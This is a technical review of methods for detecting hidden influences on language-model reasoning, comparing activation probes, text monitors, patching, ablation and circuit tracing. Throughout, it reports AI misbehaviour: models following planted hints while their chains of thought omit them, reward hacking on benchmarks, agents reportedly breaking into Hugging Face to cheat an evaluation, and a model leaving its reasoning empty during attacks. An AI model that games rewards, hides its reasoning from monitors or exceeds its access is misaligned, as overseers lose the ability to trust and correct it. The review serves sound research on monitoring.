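They used three kinds of hint. A "sycophancy" hint was a remark that an expert favours the option. A "consistency" hint was an inserted earlier reply in which the model appeared to have already chosen the option. A "metadata" hint was a tag in the prompt that marked the option as correct.

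One example in the paper is a science question that the model Qwen-3-8B answers with A when there is no hint. When a metadata tag points to B, the model switches to B, so the response counts as motivated. If a tag pointing to C left the answer at A, the response would be resistant. If the tag pointed to A and the model answered A, the response would be aligned, because the model would have chosen that option anyway. (Occasionally a model switches to an option that the hint doesn't favour. These cases fall outside the three labels.)

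Resistant responses are easy to recognise afterwards because the answer differs from the hint. Motivated responses are hard to tell from aligned ones because both end in the hinted answer. In the science example, Qwen's chain of thought gave reasons for B without acknowledging the tag. The chain-of-thought monitor, a small OpenAI model called GPT-5-nano, had the prompt, the reasoning, the answer and a description of the hint, but still classified the answer as not motivated by the tag. The probe flagged the response with a score of 0.954.

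Mirtaheri and Belkin wanted to study only chains of thought that didn't mention the hint, so they discarded every response that contained "hint", "expert" or "metadata". They didn't apply this filter to consistency hints, which have no comparable keyword.

The other two models were Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B. Only Qwen ran in a thinking mode, while the others wrote out steps because they were prompted to. Two thirds of the evidence therefore concerns ordinary chat models, but the paper reports results for each model, so readers can assess Qwen's separately.

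### A probe that works by comparison

Instead of a linear probe, Mirtaheri and Belkin mainly used a kernel probe, which compares a new activation x with the training activations x(i) and gives more influence to those nearby:

f(x) = Σ α(i) · exp(−d(x, x(i)) / L)

Here d is the distance between two activations, and L sets how quickly a training example loses influence as d grows. Training adjusts the weights α(i) so that f(x) is high for motivated examples and low for the rest.

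Ordinary distance is a poor guide in a space with thousands of dimensions, because two activations can differ in many ways that have nothing to do with hints. The method, called a "recursive feature machine", therefore also learns how to measure distance. After each fit, it finds the directions in which a small change in the activation would alter the prediction most, gives more weight to differences along those directions, and fits again. The researchers ran ten rounds. The method mostly outperformed a linear probe, especially before the chain of thought began, but the linear probe did better on Llama once the chain was complete.

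### Before, during and after the reasoning

The probe's earliest reading came from the last layer, just before the model wrote its first token of reasoning. It distinguished motivated cases from all others with an AUC between 0.65 and 0.82, depending on the model, the questions and the type of hint. An AUC of 0.65 is better than chance, but far too weak to judge a single response.

The researchers compared the probes with GPT-5-nano, a monitor given the full chain of thought, on the narrower task of distinguishing motivated from aligned responses. The early probe, which used none of the chain of thought, did about as well as the monitor. A probe that used activations from the end of the chain did clearly better than the monitor for Qwen and Gemma, and slightly better for Llama.

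The probes had an advantage unrelated to activations, because they learned from labelled examples while GPT-5-nano got only instructions. The researchers trained a separate probe for each combination of model, question set and hint type, on up to 3,200 questions, and tested it on new questions of the same kind. A text classifier trained on the same labels would have been a fairer comparison.

Another set of probes predicted which option the hint pointed to. For Qwen on MMLU with the expert's hint, a probe at layer 20 identified the hinted option 99% of the time at the start of the chain of thought. Its accuracy fell nearly to chance (25%) in the middle and returned to 95% by the end. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model "re-engages" with the hint as it approaches its answer.

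The dip could also occur because a single token in the middle of a chain may mostly encode the next word, as with the linear probes on DeepSeek-R1. The hint stays in the prompt, where the model can retrieve it through attention at any time. Near the end, the model is about to name an option, so information about options becomes useful again. The dip and recovery therefore don't establish whether the model dropped the hint or used it. The probes could also recover the hint accurately from responses that didn't follow it, so finding a hint in the activations is no evidence of motivated reasoning. Only the probes trained on the three labels bear on that question.

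### What else could the probe have learned?

In everyday speech, motivated reasoning means arguing for a conclusion one wants, but the labels record only that the answer changed when the hint appeared. Several properties of a question or a response correlate with such a change, and a probe could learn any of them.

Uncertainty is the most obvious candidate. A model that finds two options almost equally plausible will switch at a slight nudge, while one that is sure of its answer will probably keep it. A probe could therefore predict the switch by detecting only how unsure the model is, and nothing about the hint. Consistent with this, models switched to the hinted answer least often on algebra questions and much more often on commonsense questions, where the right answer is less clear-cut.

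Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues measured how far uncertainty alone would get a detector. They gave Qwen3-32B anecdotes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, with or without a remark such as "I think the author is in the wrong". To track the model's uncertainty, they used forced answering after each sentence and calculated the entropy

H = −Σ p(k) ln p(k)

where p(k) is the probability of answer k. With two possible answers, H is 0.69 when the model is evenly split and about 0.20 when it gives one of them 95%. Responses that followed the user's opinion had higher entropy on average, and a classifier that used only entropy separated them from independent ones with an AUC of 0.83.

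That is as good as the best early result from Mirtaheri and Belkin's probes. The comparison is rough, since the model and task differ and the entropy came from the whole chain of thought, not from the moment before it. But it means uncertainty alone can produce an AUC of 0.82. Mirtaheri and Belkin didn't run an entropy baseline. One could also run their probes on prompts without a hint. If the scores remained high on questions where the model is unsure, the probes would be detecting that the model is easy to sway, whether or not anything swayed it.

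A detector could also take a shortcut by checking whether the answer is correct. Suppose a model gets 80% of four-option questions right without help and is equally likely to follow any hint. In the aligned cases, the hinted answer is the model's own, so it is right 80% of the time. In the motivated cases, the hint points to one of the other three options, so it is right only about 7% of the time. A detector that called every wrong answer motivated would have an AUC of about 0.87 without looking at the hint. Real models follow some hints more readily than others, so the true figure would differ. When Ivanova and colleagues tried hints that could point to a wrong answer, text monitors reached AUCs above 0.96, often by checking whether the answer was right. They then changed the design so that the hint always pointed to the correct option. Mirtaheri and Belkin acknowledge that models may process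 correct and misleading hints differently, but leave this for later work.

The probe might also do some of the reasoning itself. Whether a response is motivated or aligned depends entirely on whether the hinted option matches the answer the model would have given without it. Activations at the end of the prompt can contain both the hint and a leaning towards some answer. A kernel probe is flexible enough to learn which combinations match, even if no later layer of the model makes that comparison. A linear probe can't easily do this, so the kernel probe's lead before the chain begins is what one would expect if the probe were making the comparison. (It would also be expected if the model encoded its deference to the hint in some complicated way.)

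Even if these explanations are right, a model that is undecided between A and B and picks B because of a tag has still been influenced by the hint, and its chain of thought has still left that out. But the explanations undermine the inference that a successful probe has detected an internal state that amounts to deciding to defer. Mirtaheri and Belkin say they don't yet know which features their probes rely on or whether those features play any causal part.

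### One run per prompt

Mirtaheri and Belkin based each label on one run with the hint and one without it, using greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. But even with greedy decoding, adding any sentence to a prompt can change an early token and lead to different reasoning. Some of the motivated cases may have changed for this reason and merely happened to end at the hinted option. The labels could also miss a hint's influence. If a hint raised the model's preference for B from 55% to 95%, the greedy answer could be B both times, and the response would count as aligned.

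Repeated sampling deals with much of this. Ivanova and colleagues ran each prompt 50 times with the user's opinion and 50 times without it, and compared how often the model gave the suggested answer. They counted an anecdote as sycophancy only if the opinion raised that rate by more than 30 percentage points and the model rarely gave the answer without it. For the other group, the rise had to be below 5 points.

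Even so, repeated runs don't show what caused any particular response. If a model gives an answer in 40% of runs without a hint and 70% with it, more than half of the hinted runs that end in that answer could have ended there anyway. Ivanova and colleagues corrected their scores for such cases, but a label for an individual response is still partly a guess. With a single run per prompt, we can't tell how likely that guess is to be right.

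### A motive nobody planted

Experimenters choose the hints in these tests, so they know what to look for. Reward hacking, however, arises without experimenters setting it up. A model reward hacks when it obtains the reward for a task without doing what its developers wanted, for example by finding the answer key or exploiting a bug in the grader. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes an extreme case from July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face to work out how to get away with cheating on an evaluation.

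Goodfire studied three of the most capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common benchmarks for agents. It found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs. This included copying a solution word for word from memory after being told to solve the problem independently, but also recognising that a task was an evaluation and reasoning about hidden tests. A programmer can think about hidden tests and still write an honest solution, so the share of runs with outright cheating may be much lower.

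The researchers looked for an internal signal by taking the difference between average activations on simple synthetic code examples, much as Cox and colleagues did for "yes" and "no". To interpret the resulting direction, they searched internet text for the passages that activated it most strongly. These included one about manufacturers who design computers to be fast only in speed tests, and another about a neural network that cheated at converting aerial photographs into maps by hiding information in the images. Goodfire concludes that the signal is a real concept, associated with cheating and gaming a metric, and that models "know" when they are reward hacking.

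The passages are decent evidence that the direction represents the concept of cheating, especially since the direction came from code and the passages are ordinary prose. They are weaker evidence that the model knows it is cheating, because both describe cheating by somebody else. The direction therefore responds to the topic as well as to the act. It might also respond when a model warns a user that a benchmark is easy to game, or when the model considers hardcoding a test result and decides against it. A monitor has to distinguish those runs from real hacks. A deception probe that reacts to a detective novel has the same validity problem. The natural check would be to test the direction on honest runs in which the model discusses the loophole at length but doesn't exploit it.

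Goodfire reports that its probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch hacks that chain-of-thought monitors miss. The second result doesn't show that probes are better, because any two imperfect detectors will usually miss different cases, and the monitors may also catch hacks that the probes miss. A fair test would compare how many hacks each catches at the same rate of false alarms. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the outcome. *our series b*, a company announcement, describes a platform that Goodfire supplies to customers and lists monitoring models in use as one of its purposes.

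*Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (Qu, 2026) provides independent evidence for an internal signal of this kind. Its monitor compresses the sequence of activations during a response into a few numbers and models how they change over time. Qu prepared the monitor on an early version of a coding model, without using any hacks that the model had written. After further reinforcement learning made hacking more common, the unchanged monitor detected it in the later version and located it at the point in the response where the compressed activations moved from problem solving to reasoning about the exploit. Qu also used the same representation to steer the model away from hacking while keeping its successful honest answers. This is stronger evidence than detection alone, because it suggests that the representation plays some part in the behaviour.

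### When the output already gives it away

An activation monitor is useful only if it detects something a simpler check would miss. *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, a small experiment on the forum LessWrong, shows that a monitor can easily score very well without doing so. The experiment trained a model with half a billion parameters on sums such as 25 − 12 − 18, using a grader with a planted bug that made it also accept the total obtained by ignoring the minus signs. The prompt made this loophole easy to find by showing the wrong total as someone's previous answer and including an example of copying it. Within about five training steps, the model had stopped calculating and copied the number every time.

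A linear probe detected the copying with an AUC of 0.998. But a one-line program that compared the model's answer with the number in the prompt detected every case, and a detector that used only the size of the answer had an AUC of 0.98. A probe could have given an early warning only at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and its AUC there was only 0.565.

The author then tried to produce a hack that would be harder to spot by making the grader reject any answer without several lines of working. The author hoped the model would write fake steps and finish with the copied number. Instead, the model went back to doing the arithmetic, and its accuracy rose from 0.78 to 0.91. It never produced a fake derivation by chance, so training could not reinforce one.

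This result comes from one tiny model on one artificial task, so we can't assume the same of Kimi K3. Larger models have more ways to cheat, some of which look like honest work. For example, every line of a memorised solution may be correct, so a text monitor would have to recognise the original to catch it. Recalling a solution and deriving one might well look different in the activations. If Goodfire's probes can reliably tell the two apart, they provide evidence that no simple check of the output can.

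### Would a stronger reader find it in the text?

GPT-5-nano is a weak model to compare against, and Mirtaheri and Belkin tested no stronger one. Ivanova and colleagues used GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched on. Their hint was much like the expert's: "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B." The task was again to decide whether the model given the hint had followed it or reached the answer independently. They scored each method by multiplying the share of hint-driven answers it caught by the share of independent answers it correctly cleared, so guessing scores 0.25 and a perfect method scores 1. The methods learned from one type of question, mainly moral dilemmas, and were tested on both that type and an unfamiliar one about everyday physical tasks.

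| Method | Familiar type of question | Unfamiliar type |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 reading the text, no examples | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Attention probe on activations | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Classifier that only counts words | 0.65 | 0.40 |

On the familiar type, GPT-5.2 beat every probe, including a linear one that scored 0.66. The attention probe did best on the unfamiliar type, but that test had only 20 questions, so the probe's lead could easily disappear with a larger sample. On the Reddit anecdotes, GPT-5.2 scored 0.825 when given a few labelled examples, and the linear probe scored 0.809. Both did little better than chance when the task changed to judging whether a comment was sarcastic, partly because the cut-off scores they had learned did not suit the new task.

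These results suggest that a better text monitor would close much of the gap that Mirtaheri and Belkin found, at least for hints and questions like those it was trained on. Most of their hints point to wrong answers, which would make the task easier because a strong monitor can check whether the answer is correct. But detecting an error isn't the same as finding the hint's influence in the text.

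A text monitor can also miss information that is in the text. In another test, Ivanova and colleagues asked whether Qwen3-32B would end its reasoning within the next 100 tokens. Every probe had an AUC above 0.9, even when trained on other kinds of question. In that setting, GPT-5.2 did worse than guessing, and it nearly always predicted that the reasoning was about to end. The classifier that only counts words also did far better than GPT-5.2, so the text must have contained much of the information. GPT-5.2 lacked training on this task. So when a probe beats a language model that was only given instructions, the activations may not contain any information that is missing from the text.

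The text alone often reveals reward hacking. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports on tests in which GPT-5 caught about 98% of the reward hacking in agents' logs, though it missed some subtle cases. The auditors raised roughly 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. If that is typical, an activation monitor could not find many more hacks overall, so it would have to improve on text auditors by catching the subtle cases or raising fewer false alarms. It could also use less compute. The model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds very little work, while a second language model has to read the full logs, which can run to millions of tokens.

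Even a perfect monitor of written reasoning has nothing to examine when the model writes none. GPT-6 Astra left its chain of thought empty in some of its successful attacks on a decoy system, leaving only its actions and activations to examine. Mirtaheri and Belkin's early probes read activations before the model has written any reasoning, and their best AUC was 0.82. A text classifier might achieve some of that score from the prompt alone, by guessing which questions are hard enough for a hint to matter. Mirtaheri and Belkin compared their early probes only with a monitor that read the finished chain.

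## Does the model use the information that a probe can read?

Mirtaheri and Belkin's probes recovered the hint even from responses that didn't follow it, so a successful probe doesn't show that the model relies on what the probe reads. Researchers can test this by changing the activations and checking whether the output changes.

### Information with no effect

Imagine a tiny model whose activation consists of two numbers. The first, h1, is 1 if a sum is even and −1 if it is odd. The second, h2, is 1 if the prompt is in capital letters and −1 if it isn't. The next layer computes the score for the answer "even" like this:

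s = 3 · h1 + 0 · h2

A probe on h2 detects capital letters perfectly, but changing h2 from 1 to −1 does not change s. The same change to h1 moves s from 3 to −3. If the even sums in the training data happened to be the ones written in capitals, a probe could predict the model's answers from h2 alone, and an auditor might wrongly conclude that the model decides by letter case.

Real models can carry a lot of unused information, since each layer adds to the residual stream and later layers don't have to erase what goes unused. Pan and colleagues report that Llama-2 models answering two-step questions reliably recalled the middle term but often failed to apply it in the second step. A probe for the middle term would therefore probably have succeeded on many questions where recalling it didn't help the model answer.

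In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to address a different worry, that a probe might learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the model. In a control task, every word has a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. Because words recur, a powerful probe can memorise these labels and do well on new sentences, although nothing in the model's training would lead it to encode them. If a probe is only slightly more accurate on the real task than on the control task, much of its accuracy may come from its own learning. This is a harder test than the random labels that Boppana and colleagues used, which a probe couldn't carry over to new questions. But a probe can pass it and still detect something like h2.

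### Activation patching

In activation patching, researchers copy an activation from one run of the model into another. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used it on short logic problems that models had to answer without writing any reasoning. The procedure has four steps:

1. In the clean run, the prompt states that A is true, B is false and C = (not A or not B), and asks for C. The model answers "True", and the researchers save its activations.
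2. In the corrupted run, they change one word so that B is true. The model now answers "False".
3. In the patched run, they use the corrupted prompt again but overwrite the activation at one layer and one token with the saved one. The later layers compute as usual.
4. They measure how far the output has moved back towards "True".

To compare different prompts, researchers often normalise the result:

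effect = (M(patched) − M(corrupted)) / (M(clean) − M(corrupted))

M can be any measure of how strongly the model favours the clean answer. Suppose it is the probability of "True" minus the probability of "False", and that it is 0.8 in the clean run and −0.7 in the corrupted run. If the patch raises it to 0.5, the effect is (0.5 + 0.7) / (0.8 + 0.7) = 0.8, so this one activation restored 80% of the difference. A patch with no influence scores 0. (Chen and colleagues report the raw shift, which would be 1.2 here.)

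Chen and colleagues tested four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The patch had the most effect at the truth value itself in early layers, at the end of the formula in middle layers and at the end of the question in late layers. The information that the answer depends on therefore moves to later tokens in later layers. A probe might still find B's truth value at its original token in a late layer, but changing it there usually has much less effect. The study included only problems where a model answered both versions correctly, between 35% and 77% of the total, so its findings cover successful reasoning and not failures.

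Patching also works in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that restoring a clean activation tests whether a component is sufficient for the behaviour, while inserting a corrupted one tests whether it is necessary. Each attention layer has several heads that work in parallel, and two heads may carry the same fact. Corrupting either one alone would then change nothing, because the other still supplies the fact, even though the model depends on the pair.

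### Ablation and steering

Ablation removes a component's contribution, most simply by setting its activation to zero. Yavuz (2026) shows in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* that this can be misleading. He selected 12 neurons (individual numbers inside the MLPs) in a small Qwen model that was answering questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. By the usual standard, the 12 neurons help the model recall capitals.

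Yavuz then gave the neurons the values they had on other capital questions, and the lead barely changed. Their values were nearly identical on every question, so they could hardly have carried information about Paris in particular. Setting them to zero disrupted the calculation because the model depended on that nearly constant value. To test whether a component carries specific content, researchers should therefore replace its activation with an average or with its value from another prompt.

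In steering, researchers add a chosen direction v to the activation, with a strength α:

h′ = h + αv

Cox and colleagues steered the model by adding multiples of their yes-minus-no direction, which flipped many answers. Researchers also steer with features from sparse autoencoders and use steering to suppress evaluation awareness. A change in the output establishes that later layers respond to the added direction v, but not that the model relies on v when nobody adds it.

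### Tracing the steps

These interventions test only the components that researchers thought to test. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) instead set out to discover the steps. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small, non-reasoning Anthropic model from October 2024.

A single neuron often responds to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a second network to reproduce the output of Haiku's MLPs using 30 million features, only a few of which are active at any time. Many of the features have a recognisable meaning, which the researchers infer from the texts that activate them. Replacing the MLPs with this network gives a "replacement model", which imitates Haiku imperfectly. For each prompt, the researchers therefore add correction terms called "error nodes", which make up the difference but can't be interpreted. They also copy Haiku's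 attention patterns and hold them fixed.

The researchers can then calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the next token. They use these contributions to build an attribution graph, with features as nodes and their influence on each other as edges. The graph describes the replacement model, so they test the hypotheses they draw from it by intervening on Haiku itself.

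Their introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The graph also has a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model appears to use the two-step route and a shortcut at the same time. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features in Haiku, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This swap is particularly good evidence for the two-step route, because disruption alone would be very unlikely to produce the exact city that route predicts.

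### Working backwards from the user's answer

Lindsey and colleagues also examined a case where the chain of thought misrepresents the calculation. They gave Haiku a problem that required multiplying the cosine of 23423 by 5, in a prompt where the user claimed to have worked out the final answer by hand. Haiku can't calculate this cosine directly, but it wrote an intermediate value of 0.8 as if it had.

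According to the graph, the value came from the user's answer. Features for the "4" in that answer combined with features for the upcoming multiplication by 5 to give 0.8, which is 4 divided by 5. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or division moved Haiku's response away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's suggestion, the chain of thought consistently arrived at the new number. In a comparison problem that required the square root of 64, Haiku always found 8, whatever the user suggested.

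Changing the suggestion already shows that it determined the answer, and anyone can run this test without seeing inside the model. The graph also shows how Haiku used the suggestion: it worked backwards from the suggested answer, using division to find an intermediate value that would lead to it. A probe trained on motivated and resistant responses, like Mirtaheri and Belkin's, can flag such a response but can't identify the steps that produced it.

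In another case, the researchers studied a model that others had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. For example, reward models supposedly gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate and to poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. A feature for these flaws was active in all 100 short conversations tested, whatever the topic, so detecting it is weak evidence that it influenced a given answer. Suppressing this feature and several related ones cut the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%. When the model recommended chocolate for a soup, most of the influence toward that answer came through other pathways, but suppressing the same features still changed the answer to "vegetables".

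The researchers got satisfying insight from their graphs on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even there the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. Because the method holds attention fixed, the cosine graph can't explain why Haiku attended to the user's answer. The researchers also started that example with a clear guess about what they would find, which an auditor often won't have. For some of their interventions, the procedure guarantees that effects inside the model will match the graph, so they treat changes in the model's output as the most important check.

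### Why long chains of thought are harder

An attribution graph explains one token, while a reasoning model may write thousands before it answers. Repeating the analysis for every token wouldn't be enough, because each written token affects the computation that follows. If researchers change an activation at token 50, the model may write a different word at token 51 and build on it. A few sentences later, the two runs may have no matching tokens left to patch. Two unaltered runs can also diverge, because the model samples its tokens at random. The model can also correct a disturbance later in the text.

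Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, adapted patching to a sequence of tokens. They tested Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small ordinary model, on 32 short arithmetic word problems. In the clean run, a worked example in the prompt got the model to write out its steps. In the corrupted run, the example gave only an answer, and so did the model. They took the output of one attention head at one token of the written steps and inserted it into the same head in the corrupted run, just after "The answer is". They repeated this for every token, layer and head.

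No single head shifted the output much, so the researchers grouped the tokens by part of speech, chose the three most effective heads for each group and patched all of the chosen heads together. They then measured the distance between the resulting next-token probabilities and those of the clean run, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 0.69. On average, patching reduced the distance from 0.387 to 0.242. Activations from a different problem helped less, and random numbers didn't reproduce the improvement. The heads therefore seem to carry both content specific to the problem and something more general about solving problems in steps.

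The researchers also set the chosen heads to zero, with these effects on accuracy:

| Heads set to zero | Bare equation | Word problem, direct answer | Word problem, written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4% | 31.3% | 65.6% |
| Chosen by patching in real activations | 9.4% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Chosen by patching in random activations | 18.8% | 6.3% | 12.5% |
| Chosen at random | 34.4% | 15.6% | 37.5% |

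After the chosen heads were removed, the model solved none of the 32 problems with written steps. But removing heads chosen by their response to meaningless random activations did almost as much damage, leaving the model able to solve only four (12.5%). Many of these heads may be sensitive to any disturbance. Dura and colleagues also removed heads by setting them to zero, a method that gave a misleading result in Yavuz's test on capital cities. The chosen heads mattered for bare equations too, so they aren't specific to written reasoning, and Dura and colleagues don't claim that they are.

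The method also largely avoids the feedback problem instead of solving it. The researchers take activations from many tokens, but they insert them all at one place and measure only the first token of the answer, so they don't observe how a change in the middle of the reasoning alters the text that follows.

### Rewriting one sentence at a time

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, intervened on the text so that their measurements included this feedback. They studied a 14-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and chose ten mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, they took one chain of thought that led to the right answer and one that led to a wrong answer. These 20 chains averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens.

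To measure the importance of a sentence, they cut the chain just before it and let the model continue 100 times. They kept the continuations whose next sentence had a different meaning from the original and compared their final answers with those from 100 continuations that included the original sentence:

importance = Σ p(a) ln(p(a) / q(a))

Here p(a) is the share of continuations that end in answer a without the sentence, and q(a) is the share with it. If there are only two possible answers and the sentence raises the share of correct ones from 20% to 90%, its importance is 1.36. If it raises the share from 50% to 55%, its importance is 0.005.

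Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt were the most important when measured by resampling, clearly ahead of those that carried out calculations. Forced answering ranked calculations first. The rankings differ because a model that has chosen a plan will often do the same calculation even if the sentence where it first appeared is deleted, so resampling attributes the result to the plan.

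One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasons that each of the five digits needs four binary digits, which gives 20. In sentence 13, it decides to convert the number to decimal. The conversion gives 419,430 and leads to the right answer, which is 19 because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three digits. The share of continuations that reached the right answer fell across sentences 6 to 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13. Forced answering missed this sentence because the model had not yet calculated anything that would change its answer. Scalena and colleagues also used forced answering to locate a model's commitment, so the sentence where the forced answer jumps in their experiments may be carrying out a decision that the model wrote much earlier.

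Bogdan and colleagues also used two methods that, unlike resampling, need access to the model's activations. First, they found attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences, mostly ones that state a plan, express doubt or check a result. Sentences that received more of this attention tended to have more influence on later sentences, but the rank correlation was only 0.22. Second, they blocked all attention to one sentence and measured how the probabilities of later tokens changed while the text stayed the same, which isolates the sentence's direct influence through the activations. These results correlated with the resampling results at 0.20 on average, and at 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart.

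The researchers consider these correlations substantial, given that the methods measure different kinds of influence and resampling is noisy. The correlation was positive in 19 of the 20 chains, so the agreement is unlikely to be due to chance. It is still much too weak for the attention measures to replace resampling. A substitute that needs less compute would be valuable, because resampling every sentence in a chain of this length takes roughly 14,000 continuations, or about 30 million tokens.

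### Can an intervention create the effect it finds?

Suppose the tiny model from the beginning had a third number that was 0 on every real prompt, and that the next layer multiplied it by 5. Steering along that number would easily change the answer, although the model never uses it. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant and colleagues (2025) show that many common interventions also produce activations unlike any that the model produces by itself. They point out that Lindsey and colleagues multiplied features by up to 15 in some experiments.

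Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured how badly this can mislead researchers. They used four language models with up to 7 billion parameters, on tasks that required choosing between "he" and "she" or between "is" and "are". They added pathways to the models that were inactive on every test prompt but could become active when an intervention pushed the activations outside their natural range. Liu and Chen could switch these pathways off, so they knew which interventions succeeded only because of the added pathways.

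The worst results came from distributed alignment search, a method that uses training to find a direction along which swapping activations changes the answer. On the pronoun task, with three of the four kinds of planted pathway, 81% to 100% of its successes depended mainly on the planted pathway. The training had found the easiest way to change the output rather than the way the model itself produces it. Checking whether the altered activations looked natural didn't help either, because on that task the false successes were typically closer to natural activations than the genuine successes were.

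Liu and Chen also tested the models without planted pathways. They repeated successful interventions while keeping every later neuron they monitored within the range it has in ordinary runs with the same answer. This should remove much of an intervention's effect if it works through unnatural activity, but with standard methods that happened in at most 0.8% of successes. The result answers the objection fairly well, but the test detected at most 2.6% of planted cases in which an intervention put neurons into an unnatural combination while each stayed within its normal range. Qwen2.5-7B was also an exception when the researchers barred the search from the most obvious directions. The search then seldom succeeded, but about 30% of its successes on "is" and "are" looked suspicious.

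The objection is therefore much weaker against a simple swap between two real runs than against a trained direction or a feature amplified to many times its normal strength. It hardly applies to resampling, because the model generates every continuation itself.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

A circuit is a set of components and connections that accounts for a particular behaviour. Even if every intervention is realistic, more than one circuit may pass the same tests. Méloux and colleagues argued this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), using a network small enough to check exhaustively. It had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Many parts of the network computed XOR perfectly on their own, and each part had several valid interpretations. Researchers' criteria can't single out one of them as the explanation,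 so the explanation isn't identifiable in the statistical sense.

Yavuz found a similar effect in language models. Goodfire had reported that removing 18 neurons changed Qwen3-32B's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba", the intermediate answer from the riddle's first step. Yavuz wrote 20 such two-step questions and tested three smaller models on those they could answer. For each question, he chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the question's first step. The models then preferred the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, but never did so when he patched 12 random neurons instead. Part of the effect was general disruption, because activations from an unrelated question also weakened the right answer considerably.

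He then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group. Sometimes a single neuron was enough to change the answer. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it. So finding a group of neurons that changes the answer doesn't show that it is the only one.

This becomes a practical problem when someone has to rely on the explanation. The EU's AI Act requires technical documentation for high-risk systems, and Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked whether two competent analysts would write the same explanation. He ran circuit discovery on GPT-2 small, using a standard task in which the model must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. He tried 15,840 combinations of settings, all drawn from published work, and turned each resulting circuit into a standard statement of where the behaviour is located in the model and how many components it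 involves.

Of these combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit, and two circuits chosen at random led to different statements about the behaviour 73% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in many components, mainly in early layers, and the next most common placed it in a few, mainly in late layers. Some of this disagreement is only about circuit size. When Mahale compared only the locations of circuits of equal size, the disagreement rate fell to 27%, compared with 38% for random circuits. The circuits therefore contain some information about the model, but too little for an auditor to accept one analyst's account as the explanation.

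The best reply is that different circuits may do the same thing. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for copying a token from earlier in a sequence, using five models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. They varied how common the tokens were and repeated each extraction three times. The circuits had different connections, but those found with rare tokens also worked on common ones and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99% of their performance. As a check, they trained small models to use two different rules, and their tests detected the difference. On this view, the discovery method returns one of many equivalent descriptions of a single mechanism.

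Mahale considered this reply and found that his circuits didn't behave alike, with agreement barely above chance. The two results are compatible because Makou and colleagues kept the discovery method fixed and varied its inputs, while Mahale varied the method itself. About a third of Mahale's circuits had only ten of the model's 32,491 connections, and fragments that small may behave differently even if they belong to the same mechanism. Both studies used small models and simple tasks, so they don't show how much circuits would vary in a model that reasons over thousands of tokens.

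An evaluator often doesn't need a unique circuit. If suppressing the features for a user's suggestion changes Haiku's answer, the suggestion influenced the answer, even if many other circuits could describe the same computation. Negative results are a bigger problem. If researchers ablate every component they know is connected to a hint and the answer stays the same, the model may have ignored the hint or used a second copy of it that nobody found.

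## Do sparse autoencoder features stand for reasoning?

Researchers can only ablate components they have found, so a list of everything a model represents at a given layer would help. Sparse autoencoders are meant to produce such a list without anyone choosing the concepts in advance. In reasoning models, researchers have used them to find features that seem to represent doubt, backtracking and self-checking, but these features might only track the words that usually accompany reasoning. If a feature did represent reconsidering, an evaluator could use it, for example, to check whether a "wait" in the chain of thought reflects anything inside the model.

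### More concepts than dimensions

Superposition is the usual explanation for why a single neuron responds to many unrelated things. It is the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions. In this view, each concept has a direction, and the activation is a weighted sum of the directions of the concepts present. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions, which barely interfere as long as only a few are active at once. "Dog" and "tax law" can therefore use many of the same dimensions and remain distinguishable.

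A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover these directions from recorded activations. Its encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list f of feature strengths, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

f = max(0, E x + b)

x̂ = D f + c

E and D are tables of weights, b and c are constants, and the maximum sets negative strengths to zero. Each column d(i) of D is the direction of one feature. Training minimises

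loss = |x − x̂|² + λ Σ f(i) · |d(i)|

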